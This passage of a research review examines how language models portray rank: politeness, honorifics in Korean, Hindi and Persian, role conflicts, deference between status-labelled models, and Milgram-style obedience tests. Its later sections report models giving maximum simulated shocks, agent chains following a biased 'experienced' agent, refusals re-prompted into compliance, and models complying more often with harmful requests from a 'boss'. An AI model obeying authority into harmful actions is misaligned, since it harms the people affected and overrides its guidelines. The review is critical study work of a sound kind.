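But the models used more negative politeness than people did, and the difference was clearest when the work was good. People who liked a performance gave compliments and hedged less, while the models gave compliments but kept hedging. Zhao and Hawkins worry that listeners could take hedged praise for faint praise. The overall difference in the mix of strategies was statistically significant but small (a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.023, where 0 means identical mixes). Two language models did the labelling, with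 manual checks and corrections.

The labels don't explain why the raters liked the models' replies, because preferred and rejected replies used nearly the same mix of strategies. Zhao and Hawkins guess that some raters ignored the hearts and the goal and picked whatever sounded nicer. If so, the 66% is much stronger evidence that models write pleasantly than that they write appropriately.

The experiment did not vary power. The speaker "knows a lot about giving presentations", which confers some status, but neither person controls anything the other needs. Some prompts in the multiple-choice experiment described the speaker as a teacher, a friend or a colleague, but they also changed the speaker's race, gender and city, so they can't isolate the effect of rank. The results therefore show how models behave when neither person has power over the other.

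Those habits could still matter in a simulated office. Negative politeness suits an employee writing to the boss, so a model that overuses it should play employees convincingly. But a simulated boss might also hedge and apologise to their own staff. Every message would look courteous, and raters might well prefer it to a real manager's, but the manners of bosses and employees would differ too little. This prediction could be tested simply by running the same scenarios with a boss, a peer and a subordinate as the speaker. All the models in the study now have successors, which may hedge less.

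### Languages with rank in the grammar

Korean speakers have to pick a verb ending that suits their relationship with the listener, whereas an English speaker can write "The report is late" to anyone. *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026) lists six styles of ending. Four of them depend on the two people's social positions, though two of those four are falling out of use. Most modern conversation uses three styles. For example, "I'm going" can be *gamnida* in the formal polite style, *gayo* in the informal polite style or *ga* in the casual style used with close friends and family.

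*LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models as Korean car assistants and told each one which speech style to use. On average, the models kept to the assigned style in 87% of replies when it was casual, 66% when it was formal polite and 55% when it was informal polite. A single sentence in the wrong style failed the whole reply. The most common mistake was confusing the two polite styles, which would make an employee sound inconsistent but not disrespectful.

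The models varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept to the informal polite style in 86% of replies and Llama 3.3 70B in 20%. The models were told which style to use, so the scores don't show whether they could work out the right style from a job title. But a model that can't keep to a style when told to will portray rank inconsistently, however well it understands rank.

Hindi and Bengali speakers have to make a similar choice even when they talk about someone who isn't there. In Hindi, "She is a doctor" is either *ve chikitsak hain*, which shows respect, or *vaha chikitsak hai*, which doesn't. In *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*, Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (2025) examined 10,000 Wikipedia articles in each language and found respectful forms in 86.6% of the Bengali ones and 77.9% of the Hindi ones.

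The use of respectful forms depended on more than a person's importance. Infamous people, foreigners and the young tended to get plain forms. Hindi articles used respectful forms about 4.5 times as often as plain ones for men, but only about twice as often for women. Malala Yousafzai, who won the Nobel Peace Prize, gets respectful forms in Bengali but plain ones in Hindi.

Mukherjee and colleagues then had six models write about people with similar attributes, either directly in Hindi or Bengali or by translating their own English text. When GPT-4o translated into Hindi and was given the person's name, it used respectful forms only 56.1% of the time, well below the Wikipedia rate for either language. The researchers also report that several models used respectful forms in Bengali more often than Wikipedia does, but they swapped the two Wikipedia percentages in that comparison, so this result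 is doubtful. When the prompt left out the name, GPT-4o tended to distinguish less by fame, age or gender. The study is about public standing rather than bosses, because none of the people had a rank relative to the writer.

### Refusing the boss's coffee

Taarof is a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people often decline what they want, at least at first, offer what they may not wish to give, and play down compliments. For example, when a taxi driver in Iran refuses the fare, saying "Be my guest this time", the passenger is supposed to insist on paying.

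*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) has 450 role-play scenarios about taarof, 70% of which call for it. In several, the right response depends on rank. If a boss who is getting up for coffee offers some to an employee, the employee should decline at first. If a professor points a student to the better chair, the student should insist that the professor take it. But a model that always declined offers would fail another scenario, in which an employee has brought a traditional tea to a meeting and offers it to the chief executive. The executive should accept, because refusing could seem disrespectful.

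Five models gave the expected response in 34 to 42% of the scenarios that called for taarof, compared with 81.8% for native Persian speakers. The models responded as expected in 76 to 93% of the scenarios where taarof was out of place, so their errors came mainly from not using it when they should have.

Among the study's other human groups, non-Iranians scored 42.3%, about the same as the best model, and people from Iranian families abroad scored 60.0%. The result therefore seems less peculiar to machines, since a model prompted in English behaved much like a foreigner who had never learned the custom. Each human group had only 11 people, however. GPT-4 judged the models' responses, though it agreed with human judgements in 94% of a sample of 50.

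Responses could be polite without following the custom. A standard classifier labelled 84.5% of Llama 3's responses as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% fitted the custom. When the professor offered the student the chair, Llama 3 thanked the professor and bowed slightly, which would be polite in many countries but still meant accepting the professor's seat.

The models could do better than their scores in English suggested. When the scenarios were in Persian, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, and GPT-4o's rose by 33.1 points. On a set of test scenarios, a dozen worked examples in English raised Llama 3's score from 37.2% to 57.6%. Preference tuning, which trained it to favor right responses over wrong ones, raised its score to 79.5%, close to that of native speakers. The tested models are now old, and newer ones may do better without such help.

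### Whose boss?

A prompt that reads "You are the boss" leaves out the country, the industry and the boss's gender, so the model has to fill these in. The language of the prompt seems to be one of the strongest clues. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) had three models draft emails to a supervisor that asked for favours, disagreed or refused something. All three left more for the supervisor to infer when the prompt was in Japanese than in English.

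Naming the country may work less well. In the taarof experiment, removing "in Iran" from the English prompts made little difference to the scores of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku or DeepSeek V3, though it lowered Llama 3's by 11.7 points. A researcher who writes "You are a manager in Tehran" in English may therefore get a manager with the manners of an English speaker.

The models in the taarof study also tended to assume that they were men, although the prompts didn't specify a gender. Some justified paying for dinner on the grounds that the man should pay, which isn't the reason for paying under taarof. If models also assume that "the boss" is a man, the Enron emails suggest that this could affect how often the character pulls rank.

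Politeness theory allows for cultural differences, because people can assign different values to imposition, power and distance. *Manipulation of Perceived Politeness in a Web-based Email Discourse* (2019) notes that perceptions of all three vary between cultures. The same request to the same boss may therefore weigh 9 in one country and 6 in another, so there is no single human difference in manners between ranks for a model to match.

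The evidence weakly suggests that models prompted in English simulate something like an English-speaking office by default. None of these experiments settles this, because none varied both the language and the speaker's rank. An experiment that did would have a model play the same boss, peer and subordinate in several languages, then compare the differences between ranks with those among native speakers of each language.

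### When two duties collide

Rank brings obligations as well as manners, and people have several roles at once. *ROLECONFLICTBENCH* (Shin, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested which obligation a model puts first. It covered 65 roles in five areas: family, occupation, society, personal relationships and religion. GPT-4.1 wrote three expectations for each role and three situations for each expectation, from routine to critical, then combined pairs of situations from different areas into 13,914 short first-person stories.

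In one story, the narrator's sister has just lost her job and is in tears, while colleagues are waiting for an answer before they can continue a project. The story stops before the narrator decides, and the model must answer, "Which role should I prioritize more in this situation?" The benchmark labels the sister's need critical and the colleagues' need only important, so a model that went by urgency would choose the sister.

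The score measures how far a model departs from that rule. For each pair of roles, Shin and colleagues take the share of stories in which the model picks the first role and compare it with a target, which is 1 when that role's situation is more urgent, 0.5 when the two are equally urgent, and 0 when it is less urgent. They square the differences, average them over all pairs for each of these three conditions, add the three averages and multiply by 100. A model that follows the rule perfectly scores 0, one that picks by coin toss scores 50, and one that always favours the same role in each pair scores 125.

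Ten models scored between 72 and 86, where higher is worse and random choice scores 50. Shin and colleagues conclude that the models did worse than chance, but the scores don't show that they followed urgency less often than random choice would. A model that followed urgency in half of the pairs, stuck to a favourite role in the other half, and always broke ties the same way would score 75, even though it would pick the more urgent side in 75% of the unequal stories, compared with 50% for random choice. Consistent preferences raise the score a lot, even in ties, where a preference does no harm. The scores do show that the roles involved affected the models' choices a good deal.

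The models mostly favoured jobs and family. To measure this, the researchers gave each role a strength, π, such that role i beats role j with probability π_i / (π_i + π_j). They then averaged the strengths within each area and scaled the averages to add up to 100%. GPT-4.1 gave 70.3% to occupations and 16.3% to family, so a typical job would beat a typical family role about 81% of the time. Smaller models and those with public weights spread their preferences more evenly and often put family first.

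Some of these preferences are reasonable. GPT-4.1's top roles included air traffic controller, ambulance driver and lifeguard, and few people would want an air traffic controller to leave mid-shift for a family matter. Others are harder to defend. GPT-4.1 ranked fathers and other male relatives above their female counterparts, although the expectations and situations were the same. Family's share rose from 16.3% to 26.7% when the user mentioned being a man, but only to 18.6% when the user mentioned being a woman.

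The benchmark has no human answers to the dilemmas. People might also favour family or work regardless of urgency, perhaps more than the models do. Three people judged which situation was more urgent in 300 pairs, and their majority view matched the labels 98% of the time, but someone can agree that a sister's crisis is more urgent than a work email and still answer the email first. Shin and colleagues note that a duty to one's parents can legitimately outweigh urgency in some cultures, and that their criteria may reflect Western norms.

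The benchmark also never tests conflicts between two duties of rank, because it pairs roles only from different areas. Middle managers often face such conflicts. For example, a director might want a list of redundancies by tonight when a team member who could be on it has asked to talk. The manager has a duty to the director as a subordinate and to the team member as a boss. Adding stories like this to the test, and giving it to people as well as models, would show which duty a model puts first.

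## Who gives way when models of different rank disagree?

When a team has to settle on one answer, rank affects who gives way. In a 1954 study of B-26 bomber crews, pilots had more influence over the crew's decisions than navigators, and navigators had more than gunners. The pattern held even when the pilot was wrong, and also when the crew had to make up a story from ambiguous material, a task at which pilots have no obvious advantage. Berger, Cohen and Zelditch (1971), in *Status Characteristics and Social Interaction*, explained a dozen or so similar findings using expectation states theory, which describes how a person's standing in one area comes to count in another.

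### From rank to influence

The theory applies to people who share a task, want to get it right and think it proper to use each other's opinions. Suppose that a sergeant and a captain have to judge something that neither has judged before. Four steps lead from their difference in rank to a difference in influence:

- Activation: the difference in rank brings to mind what the sergeant believes about sergeants and captains in general.
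- Burden of proof: the sergeant treats those beliefs as relevant to the task unless there is a reason not to.
- Consistency: because captain is the more valued rank, the sergeant expects the captain to be better at the task.
- Behaviour: the person with the higher expected ability gets more requests for an opinion, contributes more, receives more praise and gives way less.

The burden of proof assumption is the boldest. Under it, people treat rank as relevant to a task unless they have reason to think it isn't. Most people already believe that academic standing has nothing to do with athletic ability, so a professor wouldn't expect to beat a student at basketball. But few people have a view on whether captains are good at judging patterns, so the assumption implies that a captain's rank would matter in that task.

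Berger and colleagues showed each of 180 Air Force staff sergeants a large rectangle made up of small black and white ones and asked which colour covered more of it. Either answer was almost equally plausible, but the researchers said that judging correctly depended on an ability called "contrast sensitivity". They told some sergeants that their partner was a captain and others that their partner was an airman third class, in each case from a unit too distant for either to command the other. The partner was really another staff sergeant.

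On each trial, the sergeant made a first choice, saw what was supposedly the partner's choice, and made a final choice. A machine controlled what appeared on each console, so the researchers decided how often the partners seemed to disagree. The table shows how often the sergeants gave way in these disagreements.

| What the sergeant knew | Partner an airman | Partner a captain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
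| The partner's rank | 19% | 25% | 6 points |
| Also that the higher-ranked partner had the better score on a general test | 18% | 26% | 8 points |
| Also that people with better scores did better at the task | 12% | 26% | 14 points |

The sergeants gave way to captains more often, as the theory predicts, but they still kept their own answer about three times in four. The evidence for an effect of rank alone is weak, because the difference, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, is about 1.5 times its standard error, below the usual threshold of about 2. The other two differences exceed that threshold, at 2.7 and 4.1.

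The extra information changed how the sergeants treated airmen but not how they treated captains. Berger and colleagues suggest that the sergeants at first doubted they were much better than younger enlisted men. No sergeant had a partner of equal rank, so the experiment doesn't show whether captains made sergeants yield more or airmen made them yield less.

Education had a similar effect in an earlier experiment by Moore. Junior college students deferred more to a partner from Stanford than to one from a local high school. Moore told some of them that students from the higher-status school did better at the task, but this made no significant difference.

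The effects reported in studies of people differ in size, sometimes widely, as Kalkhoff and Thye (2006) noted in *Expectation States Theory and Research*, the first formal meta-analysis of this research. In *Current Research in Social Psychology*, Thye and Kalkhoff found that results depend substantially on the exact protocol and on how many participants the researchers exclude. Berger and colleagues, for example, excluded anyone who was clearly suspicious of the set-up.

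### Two copies of the same model

Barkett's film-review experiment adapts this one for language models. Each model's system prompt described its status from the start, and a trial then had four steps:

1. Both models read the same review and rated it from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive).
2. Each learned about the partner's education, experience, achievements and expertise, and that the partner would see its own.
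3. Each saw both ratings.
4. Each gave a final rating, after reading that taking the partner's judgement into account was "both legitimate and valuable".

A model counted as deferring if its final rating moved more than 0.01 towards its partner's first rating, so a shift from 0.80 to 0.82 counted as much as a complete change of mind. Barkett used GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, both long since superseded. Each row of the table covers about 500 reviews.

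| First model | Second model | First deferred | Second deferred | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, senior | GPT-4.1-nano, junior | 24.1% | 59.2% | 35.1 points |
| GPT-4.1-nano, peer | GPT-4.1-nano, peer | 42.5% | 44.1% | 1.6 points |
| GPT-4.1-nano, senior | GPT-3.5, junior | 37.1% | 77.6% | 40.5 points |
| GPT-4.1-nano, junior | GPT-3.5, senior | 77.1% | 74.1% | −3.0 points |
| GPT-4.1-nano, peer | GPT-3.5, peer | 75.7% | 77.9% | 2.2 points |
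| GPT-4.1-nano, no status given | GPT-3.5, no status given | 75.8% | 75.4% | −0.4 points |

The peer condition, which the sergeants' experiment lacked, helps show where the 35-point gap comes from. The senior copy gave way 18 points less often than it did as a peer, and the junior copy gave way 15 points more often, so the two labels seem to have mattered about equally.

However, the deference rate covers all trials, including those in which both models gave the same first rating and had nothing to defer about. It is the product of two probabilities:

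deference rate = P(first ratings differ) × P(model moves towards partner | first ratings differ)

The machine in the sergeants' experiment controlled the first probability. In Barkett's experiment, that probability could vary between kinds of pair, and the confidence intervals suggest that this mattered a lot.

The 1.6-point difference between the two peers has a reported interval of 0.4 to 3.0 points. An interval that narrow implies that both peers moved or neither did in all but about 11 of 497 trials. If they had decided independently, exactly one would have moved in about half of the trials, and the margin of error would have been about 6 points either way. The most likely explanation is that the two copies often gave the same rating and that, when they didn't, each moved towards the other. If so, the peers' deference rate mostly measures how often they disagreed.

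This makes the junior's 59% harder to interpret. The labels were already in the system prompts when the models gave their first ratings, so an "expert" and a "trainee" may have disagreed more often than two peers did. Suppose the expert and trainee disagreed in 60% of trials and the peers in 45%. A model that gave way in nearly every disagreement would then score about 59% as a junior and 44% as a peer, though it was equally deferential in both roles.

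More disagreement would have raised the senior's rate, so it can't explain the fall to 24%. The firmer finding is therefore that a model told it was in charge stood its ground. The sergeants' results were somewhat similar. They gave way less after learning that they had outscored the airman, but didn't give way more after learning that the captain had outscored them.

### Does ability outweigh status?

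Barkett concludes from the mixed pairs that differences in capability affect deference more than differences in status do. When the second model in a pair was a junior copy of GPT-4.1-nano, it gave way 15 points more often than a peer copy did. When the second model was GPT-3.5, with a stronger partner of equal status, it gave way 34 points more often than that same peer copy. Barkett suggests that a weaker model treats disagreement with a stronger one as a sign of its own error.

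But the stronger model changed just as much. GPT-4.1-nano gave way in 42.5% of trials with a copy of itself and in 75.7% with GPT-3.5. If it deferred to ability, it should have given way less often to the weaker model. Judged by the difference between partners, the effect of status was 35 percentage points and the effect of capability was 2.

It is also unclear how either model could have known which was stronger. The prompts never named the partner's model, and each model saw only a single number from its partner, such as 0.73. Barkett ranked the models by general specifications, such as how much text they can process, rather than by how well they rated reviews. The reviews were already labelled positive or negative, so it would be easy to check which model was more accurate and whether deferring improved the ratings.

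How often the models disagree better explains the results for mixed pairs. Two different models will probably give different first ratings more often than two copies of one model. If every model changes its rating in 88% of disagreements, it will defer in 44% of all trials when the pair disagrees half the time, and in 77% when the pair disagrees seven times out of eight. These figures are close to the real ones, and the calculation doesn't assume that models judge ability. The confidence intervals also fit this explanation, since they imply that one partner changed its rating while the other kept its own in only about 15 of the 498 equal-status trials.

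Barkett also notes that when the weaker model was senior, both models still gave way about three times in four, as if they had ignored a label that conflicted with their real abilities. But GPT-3.5's rate stayed between 74% and 78% whatever its label, so it may have ignored all labels. GPT-4.1-nano didn't, because being made senior cut its rate from 76% to 37%. Being made junior raised its rate by only about a point, perhaps because it already moved in nearly every disagreement. A trial with two copies of GPT-3.5, one senior and one junior, would show whether that model responds to labels at all.

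People combine conflicting signs of status. In two experiments that Berger and colleagues describe, participants who learned that they were good at one relevant skill and bad at another gave way less than those who were bad at both and more than those who were good at both. To test whether models do this too, an experimenter would have to make ability visible, perhaps with a record of past ratings. It would also help to show each model an invented partner's rating that always differed from its own by the same amount.

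### Credentials or instructions?

In a pilot, Barkett described only the models' credentials and expertise. The difference between partners was 6 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.23). The version that produced the 35-point gap also assigned positions in a hierarchy and stated whose "judgment takes precedence". The quoted wording is an instruction as well as a sign of status, and a model can follow it without any notion of respect or competence.

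Barkett concludes that models respond to explicit instructions about authority but hardly at all to subtler social cues. The pilot is weak evidence for the second claim, since rank alone also produced a six-point gap among the sergeants. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the human one counts only disagreements, but a small effect in models doesn't clearly set them apart from people.

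The experiment also can't support Barkett's claim that models, unlike people, don't carry status from one field into another. The status descriptions all concerned expertise at the task, whereas a captain's rank has nothing to do with judging black and white rectangles. Making one model the "team leader" also reintroduced the chain of command that Berger and colleagues had deliberately excluded. A closer copy of their experiment would tell the model only that its partner is an Air Force captain.

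In another experiment, *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) passed cases along a chain of agents, each of which acted once. The third agent always made a biased recommendation that conflicted with the guidelines. In some conditions, the fourth and fifth agents also read a text that stressed the third agent's experience, along with a warning that authorities may be wrong. Changing this text switched the chain's error rate between 0% and 100%, although no prompt told the other agents to follow authority.

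The contrast with the pilot may arise because Barkett's models had already committed to a rating when they saw their partner's, while the agents later in a chain may have had no answer of their own to keep. The all-or-nothing result also differs from the behavior of the sergeants, who deferred to captains by degrees. A few words about someone's experience could switch an office simulated with such a chain from never following a bad recommendation to always following it.

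### Persuading a boss and persuading a subordinate

Most tests of deference last one exchange. *Belief in Authority* (2026) criticises such short tests, and it considers cues such as "I am an expert" unrealistic. In its experiments, agents in authoritative roles have 12-turn conversations with agents representing the general public. Longer conversations also let the agents argue, which Barkett's models could not do because they exchanged only numbers.

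Vijjini and colleagues tested persuasion using the same job pairs and six models as in their pronoun study. They took openings, each consisting of an argument and the other speaker's objection, from DailyPersuasion, a collection of 13,000 dialogues. In one opening, a speaker calls for more spending on research into planets outside the solar system, and the other asks why it should come before other fields. The researchers describe the dialogues as conversations between people, but a pitch for "groundbreaking software that can significantly optimize" a supply chain sounds more like advertising.

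The researchers matched the subjects to the jobs, with science for the lab director and technician and sport for the coaches. They dropped the chefs, sales staff and customer service staff because no subject suited them. The boss did the persuading in one condition and the subordinate did in the other. After the opening, the agents continued the conversation on their own. GPT-5 then rated the agent being persuaded as unconvinced, partly convinced or fully convinced. In the table, partial and full conviction both count as success.

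| Model | Subordinate persuades boss | Boss persuades subordinate | Rank gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 6.1 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 5.9 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 3.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 2.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 1.6 points |

Bosses did better in all six models, though subordinates also succeeded fairly often, and most attempts failed whoever made them. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether these gaps are wider or narrower than those between people. In Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, the computational linguist Mario Giulianelli points out that people of lower status can gain influence by subtly mirroring their partner's words, and suggests testing whether agents can too.

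Vijjini and colleagues conclude that larger models may be less swayed by rank, but their figures are inconsistent. In the table above, the gap falls from 6.1 points in the small Llama model to 1.6 in the large one. In their turn-by-turn results, however, the large model's bosses succeed in 22.5% of conversations at turn 5 instead of 18.5%, which makes the gap 5.6 points. GPT-4.1's gap is also larger in those results, at 6.4 points instead of 3.7. Two other model families give the conclusion some support, since the gap falls with size from 4.7 to 1.8 points in Qwen and from 4.1 to 3.3 in Mistral.

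The effect of rank faded slightly as the conversations went on, but nearly all of it was still there at the end. Between turns 5 and 15, success rates fell by 0.8 to 2.4 points for both bosses and subordinates, and the gap between them shrank by less than a point in every model. Vijjini and colleagues nevertheless take these declines to mean that status matters most in the first few exchanges.

It isn't clear which agent caused the gap, because whenever the boss was the persuader, the subordinate was the one being persuaded, and vice versa. The boss might have argued more forcefully after the shared opening, or the subordinate might have given in more easily. Only the second would be authority bias, and the study had no peer condition to help separate the two explanations.

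### Was the other agent really convinced?

All these success rates depend on GPT-5's labels. Three human raters checked its labels for 50 persuasion conversations from each of three small models. They agreed with GPT-5 in 80% of cases on average, from 74% for Qwen to 84% for Llama 3.1 8B. When the labels distinguished partial from full conviction, agreement fell to 65%, so the researchers merged the two. Elsewhere they report 83% agreement for persuasion, but their detailed results give that figure for harmful compliance.

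The raters saw the judge's answer before giving their own, which probably raised agreement. They didn't check any conversations from GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Phi or the large Llama model. The third model they checked, Gemma, wasn't among the six in the main experiment.

An error rate of around 20% doesn't by itself explain a gap of six points, because random mistakes would tend to shrink a difference between bosses and subordinates. Mistakes that depend on rank are a bigger worry. A subordinate who says "That's an excellent point" to the boss may just be polite, and a judge could easily mark this as partial conviction.

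Partly convinced partners account for most of the gap between bosses and subordinates in the smaller models. At turn 5 with Llama 3.1 8B, bosses partly convinced 18.5% of their partners and fully convinced 8.1%, compared with 14.2% and 6.3% for subordinates. Full conviction accounted for only 1.8 points of the 6.1-point gap. The researchers could test whether partners were just being polite by having them make a private decision after the conversation, such as how to divide the research budget.

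Vijjini and colleagues also tried to remove authority bias by defining it in the prompt and telling the agents to show none. With GPT-5, the gap shrank to 0.2 points, but only because persuasion rarely succeeded for either rank (1.6% of conversations for subordinates and 1.8% for bosses). The instruction had made the model resist persuasion in general, whereas an agent that was merely free of authority bias would still accept good arguments from either rank. Llama 3.1 8B remained easier to persuade, at 15.8% for subordinates and 20.7% for bosses, and kept most of its original gap.

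## Do models in subordinate roles obey harmful orders?

Hurting someone on a boss's orders is a much bigger concession than changing an answer because the boss disagrees. The best-known evidence that people will obey such orders comes from Milgram's 1963 experiment at Yale University.

### What Milgram found

Each session involved an experimenter, a volunteer who played the teacher, and a "learner" who was secretly working with Milgram. The volunteer was told that the study was about memory. The teacher asked the learner questions and gave an electric shock for each wrong answer. The learner's shocks were fake, but the teacher had felt a real one of 45 volts. The shock generator had 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts, and the teacher moved up one switch after each mistake. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering, and the experimenter said to treat silence as a wrong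 answer. If the teacher objected, the experimenter used up to four scripted prods, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on."

All 40 volunteers went to 300 volts. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), five then stopped, four more stopped after 315 volts and another five stopped between 330 and 375. The other 26 (65%) went on to 450 volts. The average prediction beforehand was that 1.2% would go that far.

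An article in Scientific American counts 20 replications around the world, some closer to the original than others, and concludes that Milgram's findings still stand. The main dispute is whether the volunteers were obeying orders. Only the fourth prod is a direct order, and the psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam have pointed out that nobody continued after hearing it, as Robbins recounts in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*. An earlier prod, "The experiment requires that you continue", is closer to a reason than to an order. But the experimenter used the direct order only after the other prods had failed, so the people who heard it were already the most determined to stop.

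Milgram also counted only the shocks, not whether the teachers followed the rest of the procedure. Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026), in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, cite a recent reanalysis of the "fully obedient" volunteers, which found that they broke the memory test's rules in nearly half of their shock sequences. This makes their behavior hard to call simple obedience. Some, for example, read out the next question while the learner was still protesting, which made another wrong answer more likely.

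The 1963 experiment had no peer condition either. Every participant took instructions from a scientist at Yale, so the 65% doesn't show how many would have continued if another volunteer had been in charge.

### Simulated volunteers

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, repeated Milgram's experiment with text-davinci-002, a long-obsolete OpenAI model. They simulated 100 participants by changing the teacher's name, and the model wrote what each one did as part of a story. The same model classified whether each action was a shock, and the program added the learner's next answer or the experimenter's next prod to the story.

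Of the 100 simulated teachers, 75 continued to the end of the experiment, and 23 of the 25 who stopped did so after the 300-volt shock. In Milgram's experiment, 65% continued to the end. The difference is only slightly more than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Some details were less convincing, such as when one teacher, Ms. Wagner, ended the experiment by pressing a red stop button that the model had made up.

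A bigger problem is that the model's training data almost certainly included accounts of Milgram's experiments. The model could therefore reproduce his results from memory without simulating anybody's decision, just as a psychology student could fill in plausible results without running the study.

Aher and colleagues therefore invented a new scenario. The participant believes the study is about which voices keep sleepy drivers alert. Each time the driver drives dangerously, the participant has to press a button that briefly submerges the driver in water. After 20 submersions the driver pulls over and starts honking, and after two more the driver falls silent. Again, 75 of the 100 simulated participants continued to the end.

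This makes it unlikely that the model was just repeating text about electric shocks. But the new story has the same plot, with a victim who stops cooperating after the twentieth punishment, and the model could have recognised the plot. There are no human results for the driving scenario, so nobody knows whether 75 matches how people would behave.

*Assessing Social Alignment* (Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues, 2024) used a similar procedure to test whether personality has the same effect in models as in people. In an earlier human study, more agreeable people had given stronger shocks, but GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern. On average, its "most agreeable" teachers quit at step 5.5, compared with 29.4 for teachers with no assigned personality and 33.9 for the "least agreeable". DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B showed the same pattern as GPT-4o, but less strongly.

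The researchers suggest that the models treated agreeableness as a measure of how good or evil the teacher was. An agreeable person may be reluctant both to hurt the learner and to refuse the experimenter, but only the reluctance to hurt the learner seems to have affected the models. A simulation could therefore match Milgram's 65% obedience rate and still be wrong about which people obey.

The researchers dropped Claude 3.7 Sonnet from these results because it kept apologising and declining to pretend. Dropping it is reasonable in a study of personality, but doing so would bias an estimate of how often models obey, since it would leave out the models most likely to refuse.

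### How much the name of an experiment can matter

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) shows how much a famous name can change a result. It uses Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people matched lines by length after hearing several others give the same wrong answer. About a third of people went along with the group.

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never gave the group's wrong answer when the prompt described a routine group task. When the prompt said the task was a replication of Asch's experiment, the model gave that answer 83.3% of the time. In some of these replies, it stated the right answer and then gave the group's instead. Naming the experiment had less effect when Bose replaced the lines with invented symbols, and the model gave the group's wrong answer 39.2% of the time.

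Llama 3.3 70B depended even more on the familiar material. When the prompt named the experiment and included a persona that valued group harmony, the model conformed in 46.2% of trials with lines but only 3.8% of trials with symbols. Bose notes that naming the experiment may serve as an instruction about how to behave as well as a reminder of the published result.

Bose didn't test Milgram's experiment, where it is harder to predict how recognizing the study would affect a model's behavior. A model might continue to 450 volts because that is the famous result, or refuse because people usually tell the story as a warning. Either a high or a low score could therefore come from accounts of the experiment in its training data.

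### Newer replications

Pihlakas and Dagohoy tested 11 open models, including versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and gpt-oss. Each model chose whether to press each of 12 shock buttons, and a program played the experimenter and the learner. In the condition closest to Milgram's, the models gave the final shock in 65 of 330 trials, or 20%.

Models varied widely around that average. Liquid AI's LFM2 model gave the final shock in 28 of its 30 trials, gpt-oss-20B in 20 and a small Gemma model in 15. MiniMax M2.5 and gpt-oss-120b gave it once each, and the other six models never did. The paper's abstract says that most models "reached or approached the final shock level", which is true of each model's most extreme trial but not of a typical one. Models in this condition stopped at about button 7 on average.

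Three changes to the set-up help to show what kept the models going:

- When the experimenter's last prod became a threat to shut the model down, the total hardly changed, at 61 of 330.
- When the program deleted the model's own comments from the history, leaving only the record of presses and refusals, the total rose to 105. DeepSeek V3 went from 0 to 18 out of 30.
- When the program pressed every other button on the model's behalf, the total was 101, though the model then had only half as many chances to refuse.

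The experimenter had the same authority throughout, so authority can't explain the differences. Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect that models tend to continue any pattern of actions in the history. If so, some of what looks like obedience is closer to repeating earlier actions. Having a peer give the instructions would show how much the experimenter's position adds to obedience.

The researchers also found that refusals often broke the required format. The program discarded such replies and asked again, and the model sometimes complied on the next attempt. A company's software could turn a refusal into an action in the same way, without anyone noticing.

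In CTech's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*, the brain researcher Ziv Ben-Zion describes a replication with a much higher rate. Agents based on two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi went to 450 volts in 79% of 80 runs. If a model refused because it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine being human, so the 79% partly reflects what models do after researchers overrule that kind of refusal. By contrast, Kimi K2.5 never gave the final shock in 240 trials across all of Pihlakas and Dagohoy's conditions, although the two teams may have used different versions of Kimi.

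The agents later rated the higher voltages as less moral than the lower ones, and Ben-Zion says this means they knew they had done wrong. The ratings show that the models had the relevant moral knowledge, but not that they considered it when they pressed the button or were acting against it as a distressed volunteer does.

### Harmful requests from bosses and subordinates

None of these replications varies the rank of the person giving the orders, but Vijjini and colleagues did, using the same pairs of jobs as in their persuasion test. They took requests from Do-Not-Answer, a collection of prompts that models should refuse, and had one agent put each request to the other. The agent making the request was the boss in one condition and the subordinate in the other. GPT-5 judged whether the second agent complied, and partial compliance counted.

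| Model | Subordinate asks boss | Boss asks subordinate | Rank gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1% | 9.8% | 3.7 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.1% | 11.5% | 3.4 points |
| Phi | 6.4% | 8.7% | 2.3 points |
| GPT-5 | 5.2% | 7.4% | 2.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.8% | 7.9% | 2.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% | 9.0% | 2.0 points |

All six models complied with harmful requests more often when the boss was asking. This added only two to four cases of compliance per hundred requests, but compliance was so rare that the relative increase was between 29% and 61%. An increase of that size could matter to a company that handles millions of requests. Subordinates still refused about nine times out of ten, which is the more striking result for researchers who want to simulate human obedience.

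Milgram's 65% is a poor comparison for these figures. It is the share of people who obeyed a superior, so it corresponds to the 7.4 to 11.5% in the third column, not to the gap. Milgram's volunteers also reached 450 volts through 30 small steps, while the agents faced the whole request at once. Finally, developers train models to refuse requests of this kind, and the volunteers had no training in refusing the experimenter.

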